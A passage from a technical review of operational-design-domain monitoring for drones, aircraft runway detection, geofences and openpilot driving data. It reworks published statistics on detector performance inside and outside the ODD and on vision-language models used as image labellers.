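The detector missed about half of the mannequins overall but only 13 per cent of those inside the ODD. The first row mixes images from inside and outside, so the gap between inside and outside must be larger than the table shows. Torens and colleagues give no separate figures for the images outside, but these follow from the published ones once the share *w* of mannequins that were inside the ODD is known:

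0.51 = w × 0.87 + (1 − w) × recall outside

| Share of mannequins inside the ODD | Recall outside | Precision outside |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.32 |

No more than about 59 per cent of the labelled mannequins can be in images that the ODD filter keeps, because recall outside the ODD would otherwise be negative. The filter therefore removes images containing at least about 40 per cent of the labelled mannequins. The paper doesn't report the share of images lost to filtering. That share would in any case be a poor guide to normal service, because the team planned half of the flights to break the limits.

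It is unclear whether the figures for flights inside the ODD include the blurred images from flight 12, the taped flight. The paper describes the filter as removing images with the wrong height, speed or angle, which would keep the blurred images, but a box plot contrasts the taped flight with "flights within ODD". If the figures do include the blurred images, recall on clear images was probably above 0.87.

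This detector performed worse well outside its limits, but the results don't show whether the limits are in the right place. No flight was planned at 55 or 60 m, so recall might fall just above 50 m or only near 80 m. The pooled figures also don't separate the effects of height, speed and angle. If the detector worked well at 15 m/s and failed when the camera was tilted, the speed limit would remove good images for no benefit.

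Each condition also had few flights. Only flight 5 went above 50 m, and its images share the same light and mannequin positions, so they are far from independent. If low sun cast long shadows during that flight, an analyst could mistake their effect for that of height. Flying each condition several times in random order would reduce this risk.

Some of the drop may come from the scoring. At 80 m a mannequin appears half as wide and half as tall as at 40 m. Suppose it covers 20 × 20 pixels at 40 m, and the detector's box is the right size but 4 pixels too far to the left. The overlap is 320 ÷ 480 = 0.67, so the detection counts as correct. At 80 m the mannequin covers 10 × 10 pixels, and the same 4-pixel error gives an overlap of 60 ÷ 140 = 0.43. This counts as one false detection and one miss, although the box is mostly on the mannequin and would be enough to stop a landing.

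### Whether better detection makes the landing safer

Torens and colleagues conclude that ODD monitoring can support both the performance and safety of the operation. The evidence for performance is fairly direct, within the limits of the campaign. The evidence for safety is less direct, because they measured how well the detector marked mannequins in single images, not how often an aircraft would have landed on someone.

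The filter withholds results from images outside the ODD, including correct ones, so it doesn't help the detector find more people. If 40 per cent of the mannequins were inside the ODD, the detector found about 349 without the filter, and the filter would pass on only 238 of those. False detections would fall from about 123 to 10. Precision and recall both rise because they are calculated only from images inside the ODD, but a search would still need to find the people in the other images.

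The filter's effect on safety therefore depends on what happens after a warning. In the team's design, a warning light comes on and a counter shows the pilot how many images the monitor has rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the picture and can abort the landing. Failing to detect a person outside the ODD does no harm if the pilot aborts after every warning, but the filter could reduce safety if the pilot takes a picture without boxes to mean that the landing pad is clear. The team had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, and the paper reports no test of how pilots respond.

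Failing to detect a person can lead to an unsafe landing, while a false detection keeps the aircraft from landing automatically. According to the paper, false detections can also become dangerous, for instance when the aircraft has no alternative landing site left or an attacker causes them in several places at once.

A landing decision can also draw on many images, since the detector processes up to 15 a second and a drone can hover for a few seconds before it descends. Someone who is too small to detect in one image from 80 m will probably be too small in the next, so misses are unlikely to be independent. If they were, a detector with a recall of 0.51 would miss the same person in ten images in a row with a probability of 0.49¹⁰, or less than 0.1 per cent. A safety study would have to count whole landings, which requires many more than twelve flights.

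Using mannequins also limits the result. Torens and colleagues report that the mannequins look very similar to people from above, and using them avoided flying over anyone. However, each was fixed to a base plate, so none walked, ran or moved from shade into sunlight. All flights took place within one week at one airfield, mostly over uniform ground. The 0.87 recall inside the ODD applies to those conditions, and recall could differ at a city landing pad, even at 40 m.

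### Checking the picture itself

The tape on flight 12 was a test of conditions that height, speed and angle can't reveal. The team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. A second monitor computed four properties of each image:

- **Brightness** is the average grey value, divided by 255.
- **Saturation** is the average strength of the colours, also divided by 255. Haze lowers it.
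- **Entropy** measures how varied the grey values are. With p(i) as the share of pixels that have grey value i, it is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), divided by its maximum of 8. The team used it in place of contrast, which has no standard formula.
- **Edges** is the share of pixels that reach a value of at least 25 after a filter that highlights sharp changes in brightness.

An engineer can set fixed limits for these values or derive them from the training images. Torens and colleagues describe fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to each property and excluding ranges with too little training data. Each added check rejects some good images. If four independent checks each reject 2 per cent of good images, together they reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent.

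Separate checks can also miss unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the properties vary together:

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x holds the properties of the new image, μ their averages in the training data, and Σ their covariances. Suppose brightness and entropy have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data, so brighter images usually have higher entropy. An image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 1.6, while one 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below in entropy has a distance of 4.7. Both images would pass limits of two standard deviations on each property, but the second would fail a limit of 3 on the distance.

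On the taped flight, brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on the other flights. The edge value stayed at or below 0.01 with tape and at or above 0.1 without it, so any limit between those two values separates the taped images from the rest.

The result is clear, but it covers only one strong blur at one airfield. A thinner film of dirt might leave more edges, and a sharp picture of fresh snow might contain few edges. The paper shows that the monitor can recognise the blur, but it gives no recall for flight 12 alone, so it doesn't show how many mannequins the blur hid.

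### The same comparison for runway detection

Dario and colleagues used the same four image properties in a study of landing aeroplanes and counted what each monitor rejected. They trained a detector to find the runway in synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. The detector's ODD is a cone of permitted approach positions and attitudes. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and have a roll of at most 10 degrees. Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in the training set were inside the cone, so the team removed the others before training.

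The tests covered three monitors. The ODD monitor checks position and attitude against the cone. The OOD monitor flags an image if any of its four properties is extreme compared with the training images. The third monitor records the range of the model's internal values during correct detections and flags new detections with values outside that range.

The main test used 2,212 images of 79 runways that didn't appear in training. The team counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box, and required an IoU of 0.7. By this measure the detector failed on 20.2 per cent of images. Three numbers, each a share of all images, describe a monitor:

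- Safety gain is the share with an error that the monitor rejects.
- Residual hazard is the share with an error that it accepts.
- Availability cost is the share without an error that it rejects.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

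Dario and colleagues take these results as evidence that the monitors complement each other, because a combination catches more errors than any single monitor. They also warn that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use. All three together reject about half of the errors, but they also unnecessarily reject 31 per cent of all images.

The same numbers give the failure rates outside and inside the ODD. The ODD monitor rejected 4.6 + 15.9 = 20.5 per cent of images, and 4.6 ÷ 20.5 of these were errors. Repeating the calculation for the other monitors gives this table:

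| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20.5% | 22% | 20% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 21% | 20% |
| Model behaviour | 10.6% | 38% | 18% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 18% |

The detector performed only slightly worse outside the ODD than inside. If all 2,212 images were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +7 percentage points, but the true uncertainty is larger because images of the same runway resemble each other. The ODD monitor achieved a safety gain of 4.6 per cent, close to the 4.1 per cent expected from rejecting the same share of images, 20.5 per cent, at random. The model-behaviour monitor achieved 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent for random rejection at its own rate.

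The apparent conflict with the drone result may arise because the two studies tested different distances from the boundary. The drone flew at 80 m when the limit was 50 m, and tilted its camera by 45 degrees when the limit was 10 degrees. Many of the runway images outside the cone may be only slightly outside it, where a good detector still works. If so, average performance outside an ODD depends heavily on how far outside the system goes, and an analyst should report failure rates by distance from the limit. The robustness value from signal temporal logic would supply that distance, since it measures by how much a condition fails.

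Dario and colleagues also degraded the test images with excess brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not notice. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor, with error rates calculated as before:

| Change to the images | Images with an error | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
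|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 42% | none accepted |
| Gaussian noise, large | 82% | 100% | 82% | none accepted |
| Fog, large | 29% | 95% | 30% | 23% |
| Fog, small | 24% | 40% | 22% | 26% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 19% | 31% | 41% |

The monitor eliminated all errors under medium defocus blur by rejecting every image, including the 58 per cent on which the detector was right. Rejecting every image may be acceptable for a rare fault, as the paper argues, but it leaves the aircraft without runway detection.

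The four properties perfectly separated the taped lens from clear glass at Cochstedt, but they can evidently miss other kinds of blur. Frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, almost doubled the error rate, yet the monitor rejected no more images than it did without any degradation. The images it accepted contained more errors than those it rejected.

The model-behaviour monitor also had trouble with degraded images. Under medium noise, it rejected 18 per cent of them. Of the rejected images, 20 per cent contained errors, compared with 69 per cent of the accepted ones. This is possibly because the monitor checks the values behind each box the detector draws. If noise hides the runway completely and the detector draws no box, the monitor has nothing to check. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the model-behaviour monitor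 on the rest.

### Geofences in flight and in replay

A geofence allows a condition on location to be checked by calculation. DLR's monitor for the superARTIS, an unmanned research helicopter, draws a straight line between the aircraft's last two recorded positions and checks whether it intersects a side of the fence. For example, if one side runs from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and the aircraft moves from (4, 6) to (6, 5), the two lines are y = x and y = −0.5x + 8, which meet at about (5.3, 5.3). This point is on both segments, so the aircraft has crossed the fence.

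*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* reports that the team tested the monitor before its first flight by replaying logs from past missions. They sent the recorded sensor values at the original rate to a computer identical to the one on board. The monitor's input was indistinguishable from that of a real flight, but the monitor couldn't affect the recorded path. The team considers this more realistic than a high-fidelity simulation, which is a fair claim for sensor noise and timing.

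In one reconnaissance mission, the logged path crossed the boundary of the fenced area twelve times, and the monitor detected every crossing. If the aircraft started and finished inside, it made six excursions, so an analyst who counts crossings would report twice as many violations as one who counts excursions.

As printed, the specification may cause the monitor to miss crossings when the aircraft flies due east or west. It writes the aircraft's path as a line with longitude depending on latitude, which doesn't work when the latitude stays the same. In that case it uses the aircraft's current latitude as the latitude of the supposed intersection, then requires this value to lie strictly between the last two recorded latitudes. The current latitude is one of those two, so it can't satisfy the condition. A real flight rarely holds its latitude exactly, but the specification also treats very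 small changes as zero, and the paper doesn't give the size of that tolerance. A few artificial logs with crossings in every direction would show whether the monitor misses any.

Detecting all twelve crossings confirms that the geometry worked on this path, but the helicopter may not have actually made all of them. The paper suggests faulty position estimates as a possible cause, since reflected signals or too few satellites can shift a GPS position.

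In a second recording, the team pushed an aircraft by hand across an enclosed backyard, where reflections caused errors of up to 1.5 m/s in its GPS speed. In the replay, the monitor reported 113 violations of its GPS checks and another 36 cases in which GPS disagreed with the inertial sensors. Many of the 113 violations had the same cause, such as a lack of satellites, so there were fewer than 113 separate faults.

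These alarms help analysts sort ODD violations. If a log shows the aircraft 1 m outside its fence while GPS and the inertial sensors disagree, the analyst can label that stretch "unknown" and look for another source of position data, such as landmarks in the camera images. If they agree and the aircraft is 50 m outside, position error is an unlikely explanation.

The Cochstedt flights produced a different kind of harmless violation. Besides the four fences, Torens and colleagues monitored a narrow tube around the planned route. The drone stayed inside the tube until the last waypoint and left it only to fly home, when the mission the tube was meant for was over. A timer also showed that the drone reached one waypoint late and never came close enough to another to count as having reached it. A count of tube violations would include the flight home but miss both waypoint problems.

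The fence tests at Cochstedt and in the replay did not measure whether performance changed outside the fence. They can help an analyst find departures from a permitted area, but they do not show whether a detector makes more errors outside it.

### Logs in the development of a monitor

Replaying a log on flight hardware takes as long as the original flight, but an ordinary computer can check the log much faster. In an earlier DLR project, *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2017) used Lola, a predecessor of the RTLola language, to check logs of simulated flights of up to 15 minutes. Each analysis took seconds. One check reported a jump if the distance between two GPS positions was over 1 m more than the aircraft could have covered at its measured speed.

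Adolf and colleagues also added commands that copy selected parts of a log into a new file. A 15-minute log recorded at 50 samples a second has 45,000 samples, and a 40-second violation takes up 2,000 of them. An analyst can extract those 2,000 and pass them to a slower check or to people who review the images.

The team ran its checks over a collection of logs to find the aircraft's boundaries and suitable thresholds. This is a sensible way to choose limits, but engineers then need different logs to test them.

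Volocopter, a German manufacturer of electric aircraft, made log analysis the first of four stages for its monitors. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, the stages were:

1. Run the monitor on log files, some of which satisfy the specification and some of which violate it.
2. Connect it to a simulated aircraft.
3. Run it on the aircraft's actual hardware, for example with replayed flight data.
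4. Run it alongside a real flight.

The data takes a different form at each stage. A log file is a table of values, while the test flights used a network connection with its own format. The team's main lesson was to separate the specification from the code that connects it to the data. Engineers can then replace that code at each stage without changing the specification. Any change to the specification after the first stage would invalidate the log tests.

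The connecting code checks at the start that every input in the specification has a match in the incoming data. This catches a missing altitude column, but the paper describes no check that would detect an altitude in millimetres where the specification expects metres. Engineers still have to test each new connection with known values.

One of the Volocopter monitors detects the phase of flight from signals such as rotor speed. When run on logs of earlier test flights, it marked the phases and flagged stretches with no recognisable phase for engineers. Because the sensors report at different rates, the monitor uses how often a condition held during the last second instead of comparing single readings. For a person detector that runs only during landing, an analyst could use such phase labels to find the parts of a log to check against the ODD, but would have to treat stretches without a clear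 phase as unknown.

The team also extended the geofence check to estimate the time until the aircraft would cross the boundary. A drone 60 m from the fence and approaching it at 5 m/s has 12 seconds left. The shortest such time in a finished log shows how close the flight came to a violation, which can reveal a problem before any violation occurs.

Engineers validated and refined the specifications on log files before they integrated the monitors. They did not test every monitor in flight, and *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* gives no rates of missed or false violations. Testing the monitors on logs from flights with planned violations, like the six at Cochstedt, could provide these rates. The Cochstedt team knew which limits each flight would break, so a monitor that reports nothing on the 80 m flight has missed a violation, and one that reports excessive height on a flight at 40 m has raised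 a false alarm.

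## Recorded driving images checked by people and by vision-language models

Ordinary driving doesn't follow a test plan like the one at Cochstedt, and many ODD conditions for cars, such as heavy rain or an intersection, have no column in the log. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) notes that the usual annotations of vehicle tracks leave out weather and road conditions, although the camera images show them. An analyst can look through the images or give them to a vision-language model (VLM), which gives text answers to plain-language questions about an image.

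In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum had both people and vision-language models check recorded driving images for violations of the operational design domain (ODD). They also ran driving software on the images, so their data can be used to compare how the software behaves inside and outside its ODD.

### "Rain" and "heavy rain"

The team first read the public ODD descriptions of ten driving features: seven from Tesla, GMC's Super Cruise, and two from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. All ten descriptions exclude some kind of weather, but in different words. GMC excludes "rain" and comma.ai excludes "heavy rain". Tesla excluded "rain" for Full Self-Driving (Beta) and "heavy rain" for its other features.

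A recording without any rain meets both GMC's and comma.ai's rain conditions. A drive in light rain is inside comma.ai's ODD and outside GMC's, unless the two companies mean the same amount of rain. "Sharp curves" is also ambiguous. Engineers can measure a road's curvature exactly, but the descriptions don't define how much curvature is sharp, and a novice and a racing driver would disagree.

The wording has hardly improved. Comma.ai's current *Limitations* page still lists "heavy rain" and "sharp curves". Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* lists heavy rain, while its *Intelligent Assisted Driving Limitations* and *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* mention rain without specifying how heavy. ASAM (2025), a standards body, has released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, which gives companies a common format for exact descriptions, but they still have to choose the rain rate themselves.

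Comma.ai's list also includes conditions that no single picture of the road can show, such as a trailer behind the car, extreme temperatures, strong cross-wind and a wrongly mounted device. It ends with a warning that it is not exhaustive. An image that shows none of the listed conditions may therefore still come from a drive outside the ODD.

### Choosing and labelling 1,500 images

Hildebrandt and colleagues studied openpilot's lane centering, which computes a steering angle from camera images. They used 11 conditions from its ODD that a person can judge from a picture, among them intersections, sharp curves, poor visibility, bright light and highly banked roads. The images came from three datasets:

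| Dataset | Source | Videos | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai 2016 | comma.ai | 11 | 7 |
| comma2k19 | comma.ai | 2,035 | 34 |
| External JUtah | public dashcam videos from around the world | 50 | 43 |

None of these datasets has labels for the correct steering angle, so the team ran three versions of openpilot on each image and compared their steering angles. They counted an image as a failure if any two angles differed by more than 45 degrees, because at least one version was then probably wrong. They counted it as a pass if all three angles were within 1 degree of each other. Of about 4.6 million images, 13 per cent were passes and 2 per cent were failures. The team set aside the other 85 per cent.

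The researchers drew 250 passes and 250 failures at random from each dataset, and each researcher labelled every image for all 11 conditions. They disagreed often enough that they had to meet, write rules and go through all the images again. Some images were still awkward to classify. A drive-through lane and a hiking trail both counted as inside the ODD because neither breaks a listed condition, although comma.ai is very unlikely to have intended openpilot for use on hiking trails.

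### Failures inside and outside the domain

In all three datasets, failing images were outside the ODD much more often than passing ones:

| | comma.ai 2016 | comma2k19 | External JUtah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing images outside the ODD | 59 of 250 (23.6%) | 28 of 250 (11.2%) | 113 of 250 (45.2%) |
| Failing images outside the ODD | 173 of 250 (69.2%) | 184 of 250 (73.6%) | 204 of 250 (81.6%) |
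| All sampled images outside the ODD | 232 of 500 (46.4%) | 212 of 500 (42.4%) | 317 of 500 (63.4%) |
| Odds ratio | 7.3 | 22 | 5.4 |

The paper doesn't give the odds ratios in the last row, but they follow from its counts. For comma.ai 2016, the odds that a failing image is outside the ODD are 173 to 77, or 2.25. For a passing image they are 59 to 191, or 0.31. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 7.3.

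An odds ratio suits this sample because the team fixed the numbers of passes and failures in advance. In the comma.ai 2016 sample, 59 of the 250 passes were outside the ODD and 191 were inside it. If the team had drawn 500 passes, both counts would have roughly doubled and the odds ratio would have stayed about the same, but the failure rate among images outside the ODD would have fallen. That rate is 75 per cent (173 of 232) only because half of the sample consists of failures.

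If all images were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 5 to 11 for comma.ai 2016, 14 to 36 for comma2k19 and 4 to 8 for External JUtah. The real uncertainty is larger. The 500 images from comma.ai 2016 come from only 11 videos, so dozens may show the same stretch of road in the same weather.

The balanced sample also affects the paper's best-known result. Hildebrandt and colleagues report that 46.4 and 42.4 per cent of the data in comma.ai's own two datasets are outside openpilot's ODD. Those are shares of samples in which failures make up half of the images, whereas passes outnumber failures by 13 to 2 in the recordings as a whole. Weighting the comma.ai 2016 figures accordingly gives

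(13 × 23.6 + 2 × 69.2) ÷ 15 = 29.7 per cent

and the same weights can supply failure rates for each side of the boundary:

| Reweighted estimates | comma.ai 2016 | comma2k19 | External JUtah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified images outside the ODD | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Failures among images outside | 31% | 50% | 22% |
| Failures among images inside | 6% | 4% | 5% |

These estimates are rough because 13 and 2 per cent are averages over all three datasets. In comma.ai 2016, the share of classified images outside the ODD would be 26 per cent if failures made up 5 per cent of those images, and 33 per cent if they made up 20 per cent. For comma2k19, the same assumptions give 14 and 24 per cent. All these estimates are lower than the published shares. They exclude the 85 per cent of images that were neither passes nor failures, because nobody labelled those.

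The paper's table lists 56.6 per cent of the comma.ai 2016 images as inside the ODD, but 268 of 500 is 53.6 per cent. The table's figure of 46.4 per cent for images outside the ODD is correct.

An image of conditions outside the ODD also does not necessarily record an ODD violation, because a violation requires the system to be operating. A driver who steers through an intersection with openpilot switched off does not violate the ODD, and the dashcam videos in External JUtah have no connection with comma.ai. The figure of 20 to 30 per cent for comma.ai's datasets therefore describes where people drove with a camera running. To convert it to a violation rate, an analyst would need a log signal showing whether openpilot was steering.

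Many failures happened inside the ODD (77 of 250 in comma.ai 2016 and 66 of 250 in comma2k19). Even a low failure rate inside the ODD produces many failures when most images are inside it. Hildebrandt and colleagues consider the images of these failures particularly useful to developers, because openpilot should handle them and they may reveal a fault.

### Disagreement as a measure of failure

A difference of 45 degrees between two versions of openpilot doesn't prove that either would have steered badly. *A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs* (2025), a later study of five openpilot versions, points out that the same input can have many acceptable outputs. At an intersection, one version may steer into the side road while another continues straight. An image can also pass wrongly if all three versions fail to detect the same faded lane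 marking and agree to within 1 degree.

This matters for the odds ratios because intersections were the most common reason for a failing image to be outside the ODD. Two versions are unlikely to differ by 45 degrees on a straight motorway, even if snow makes both worse at finding the lane. An intersection or a sharp curve offers several plausible paths or requires large steering angles, so part of the association may come from the shape of the road. Poor visibility, by comparison, affected 20 per cent of the failing images in comma.ai 2016 and 10 per cent in comma2k19. The paper breaks down only the failing images by condition, so it isn't possible to calculate an odds ratio for intersections or for poor visibility alone.

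The association is probably also stronger because the comparison includes only cases of near-perfect agreement and very large disagreement, leaving out everything in between. Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not capture true failures.

Some association was to be expected, since comma.ai wrote its list to warn drivers where openpilot may not work. But the list differs from a boundary that a program learns from recorded failures, because nobody fitted it to these images. The test also may not measure the reason behind a condition. For example, comma.ai links the problem with sharp curves to a limit on steering torque, but comparing the angles that openpilot requests from a picture can't show whether the car has enough torque to follow them.

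On balance, the data support a link between being outside openpilot's ODD and unstable steering output, since the link appears in three datasets, including one that comma.ai didn't collect. The data are weaker evidence that openpilot steers wrongly more often outside its ODD. Comparing openpilot's steering angles with the human driver's, where the recordings include them, would test that more directly, but it would also produce false failures when the driver turns off the road at an intersection.

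### Letting a model answer the questions

The automated check in ODD-diLLMma works in three steps:

1. A person or a language model turns each ODD condition into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the road we are driving on an intersection?"
2. A vision-language model answers every question for every image.
3. A program converts each answer into 0 for inside the ODD, 1 for outside or −1 for undefined, and joins them into a compliance vector.

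If the four conditions are intersection, sharp curve, poor visibility and bright light, in that order, the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) means that only poor visibility puts the image outside the operational design domain. An image counts as inside only if every entry is 0, so one undefined answer excludes it.

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model Vicuna, to which MiniGPT-4 adds the ability to process images. For a third version, Vicuna+, they tried 100 prompts on a tenth of the images and kept the one that agreed best with the human labels. People had placed 739 of the 1,500 images inside the ODD and 761 outside. The paper's counts give the following results:

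| | GPT-4V | Vicuna | Vicuna+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images labelled inside | 398 | 1,223 | 1,170 |
| Of these, truly inside (precision) | 294 (73.9%) | 573 (46.9%) | 656 (56.1%) |
| Share of the 739 inside images found | 40% | 78% | 89% |
| Share of the 761 outside images wrongly labelled inside | 14% | 85% | 68% |
| Correct answers to single questions | 84.4% | 92.6% | 94.2% |

Picking images at random would give a precision of 739 ÷ 1,500, or 49 per cent, so Vicuna with its first prompt did slightly worse than chance. Yet it answered 92.6 per cent of the individual questions correctly. This is possible because the correct answer to most questions is "inside". If each of the 761 outside images broke just one condition, a program that always answered "inside" would get 15,739 of the 16,500 answers right, or 95.4 per cent, but would never find a violation. Accuracy per question is therefore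 a poor measure of whether a model can check an ODD.

GPT-4V, by contrast, removed many suitable images, because it often replied that it was unsure and those answers counted as undefined. As a monitor for time outside the ODD, it would have had a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a specificity of 40 per cent. At those rates, correcting for monitor error would multiply any inaccuracy in the flagged share almost fourfold.

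GPT-4V worked better as a way to decide which images a person should look at first. On comma.ai 2016, it labelled 10 per cent of the failing images as inside the ODD. A developer who reviewed only those 25 images would find 19 of the 77 in-ODD failures (24.7 per cent), whereas 25 images picked at random would contain about 8. The team describes this as an efficiency gain of 147 per cent, but the developer would miss the other 58 in-ODD failures. Vicuna+ found a larger share of the in-ODD failures but saved less work. On comma2k19, a developer would have to review 62.4 per cent of the failing images to find 80.3 per cent of those inside the ODD.

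### Vision-language models in 2026

GPT-4V and Vicuna date from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested four later models "zero-shot", meaning without any training for the task. They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 ODD concepts. The concepts comprise 96 kinds of scenery, 55 road markings, 27 signs, 12 weather conditions and 42 "trigger conditions", which here means features of the surroundings that could impair a vehicle's perception, such as a sign that is hard to read.

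The wording and structure of the prompts made a large difference. With one long list of possible labels, GPT-4o found the right concept in 40 per cent of the images. Splitting the task among five prompts, each for an "expert" in one category, raised this to 59 per cent, and adding definitions and reasoning steps raised it to 73 per cent. Other changes made the results worse. Having the model first identify the type of road and then choose from labels that suit such a road gave only 22 per cent, probably because a mistake about the road ruled out the correct answer. Asking it to re-examine its own answers gave 36 per cent.

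The team then gave the best prompt to all four models. The table shows recall, the share of images in which the model named the labelled concept:

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Molmo-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markings | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Scenery | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Signs | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Trigger conditions | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
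| Weather | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| All categories | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Maverick was less reliable with rare markings and small areas of road damage, and Molmo had trouble with lane counts, damage and bad weather. The weather row has only 120 images, so the difference between 0.69 and 0.77 is about nine images and could be chance, but Molmo's 0.32 is too low to be explained by chance.

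An analyst can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these scores, but would also need one to correct a count of rainy hours for the model's errors. Each image has one label, for its main concept, even if it shows several others, so the score doesn't change if a model wrongly adds "light rain" to a picture of a dry road sign.

A second test did count false detections. It used Mapillary Vistas, an existing dataset of street scenes in which annotators have marked many objects per image. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.71 and 0.98. But most of the categories are common and easy to see, such as roads, buildings and standard signs, so Ünal and colleagues warn that the higher scores may overstate how ready the models are for ODD conditions. Their own images are also limited, because people picked each one for showing its concept clearly and most were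 taken in daylight, whereas a driving log contains many partly hidden signs and scenes of drizzle at dusk.

Ünal and colleagues conclude that a recall of 0.73 is insufficient for a model that is the only ODD sensor on board, but good enough for offline work in which people can catch the remaining errors. The number of tokens (pieces of text) the model must process also limits offline use. The best prompt takes about 24,500 tokens per image, not counting the image itself, so checking one image per second for an hour would take about 88 million. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may well be more accurate.

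Accuracy on single images can also hide a model's tendency to favour "yes" or "no". In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small open models yes-or-no questions about 108 real driving images in rain, fog, snow, darkness and clear daylight. They also altered the clear images to show fog, rain or snow and measured how often the models' answers changed.

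| Model | Right when the answer is yes | Right when the answer is no | Answers that changed with the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% |

PaliGemma and SmolVLM had the same overall accuracy, 66.7 per cent, but would produce very different violation counts. In an ODD check where "yes" means a violation, SmolVLM would miss more than half of the violations. Moondream would find three quarters of them but raise false alarms on over half of the questions with no violation. Rain was the hardest weather for four of the six models.

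The figures don't transfer directly to ODD monitoring, because most questions are about the driver's decision, such as whether to turn on the headlights, and a model can recognise rain but still get that decision wrong. LLaVA-OV correctly answered 92.8 per cent of the questions about the scene itself. The last column isn't an error rate, since some answers, such as whether a traffic light is visible, may rightly stay the same in rain. Still, Moondream's 13.4 per cent suggests that it barely used the weather in the picture.

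The wording of the condition also matters. When Gangisetty and colleagues negated the questions, five of the six models fell to between 37 and 52 per cent, around or below chance, and only Qwen stayed clearly above chance, at 73 per cent. For an ODD rule such as "no pedestrians on the road", it is therefore better to ask the model "Are there pedestrians on the road?" and have a program reverse the answer, as ODD-diLLMma does.

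Vague conditions cause errors that a better model can't remove. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* (Barzamini, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses AI to make each ODD condition more specific before checking the images, and reports accuracies of up to 96.8 per cent for lane marking types and 97.8 per cent for road user types. Even so, if each of 11 conditions had an independent 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 20 per cent of the images inside the ODD would be wrongly flagged as outside it.

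### Why single images do not yield episodes

Hildebrandt and colleagues' labels can be used to estimate what share of images lies outside an ODD, but not how often a car left it or for how long. Their 500 images from comma2k19 come from 34 hours of driving, an average of one every four minutes. A car crosses an intersection in a few seconds, so the sample would usually contain at most one image of a crossing, and often none. An hour with one six-minute snowstorm and an hour with 36 ten-second intersection crossings would both have 10 per cent of their images outside the ODD, although the first contains one episode and the second contains 36.

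Labelling every image doesn't solve this by itself. Suppose a model checks one image per second and wrongly reports rain in 5 per cent of dry images. An hour of dry driving gives 180 false reports, which form about 170 separate episodes if the errors are independent. Requiring episodes to last at least three seconds would remove nearly all of them, but not a long run of errors caused by a dirty windscreen.

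A single label for a whole clip can also hide when conditions change. *M4World* (2026) trains a model to generate driving video. It uses a vision-language model to label the weather and time of day from the first frame of each clip, and some clips last about a minute. If a one-minute clip starts clear and snow begins after 20 seconds, the whole clip is labeled clear. That may be acceptable for training data, but if snow is outside the ODD, a violation count based on that label would miss 40 seconds. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) includes a prompt that asks whether a video contains a scenario for at least half of its duration. Under that rule, the answer for a one-minute clip with 20 seconds in a tunnel is "no".

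To find the boundaries without labelling every image, an analyst could have a model label one image every ten seconds and then label more images wherever two neighbouring labels differ. This works for snowstorms but misses tunnels short enough to fall between two labelled images. Signals other than images can help find these tunnels. *An Empirical study on LLM-based Log Retrieval for Software Engineering Metadata Management* (2025) puts descriptions of the video and vehicle signals into one table, so that engineers can search for "driving in the snow" or "driving in the tunnel". The car's position and a map would give a tunnel's entrance and exit more precisely than any caption.

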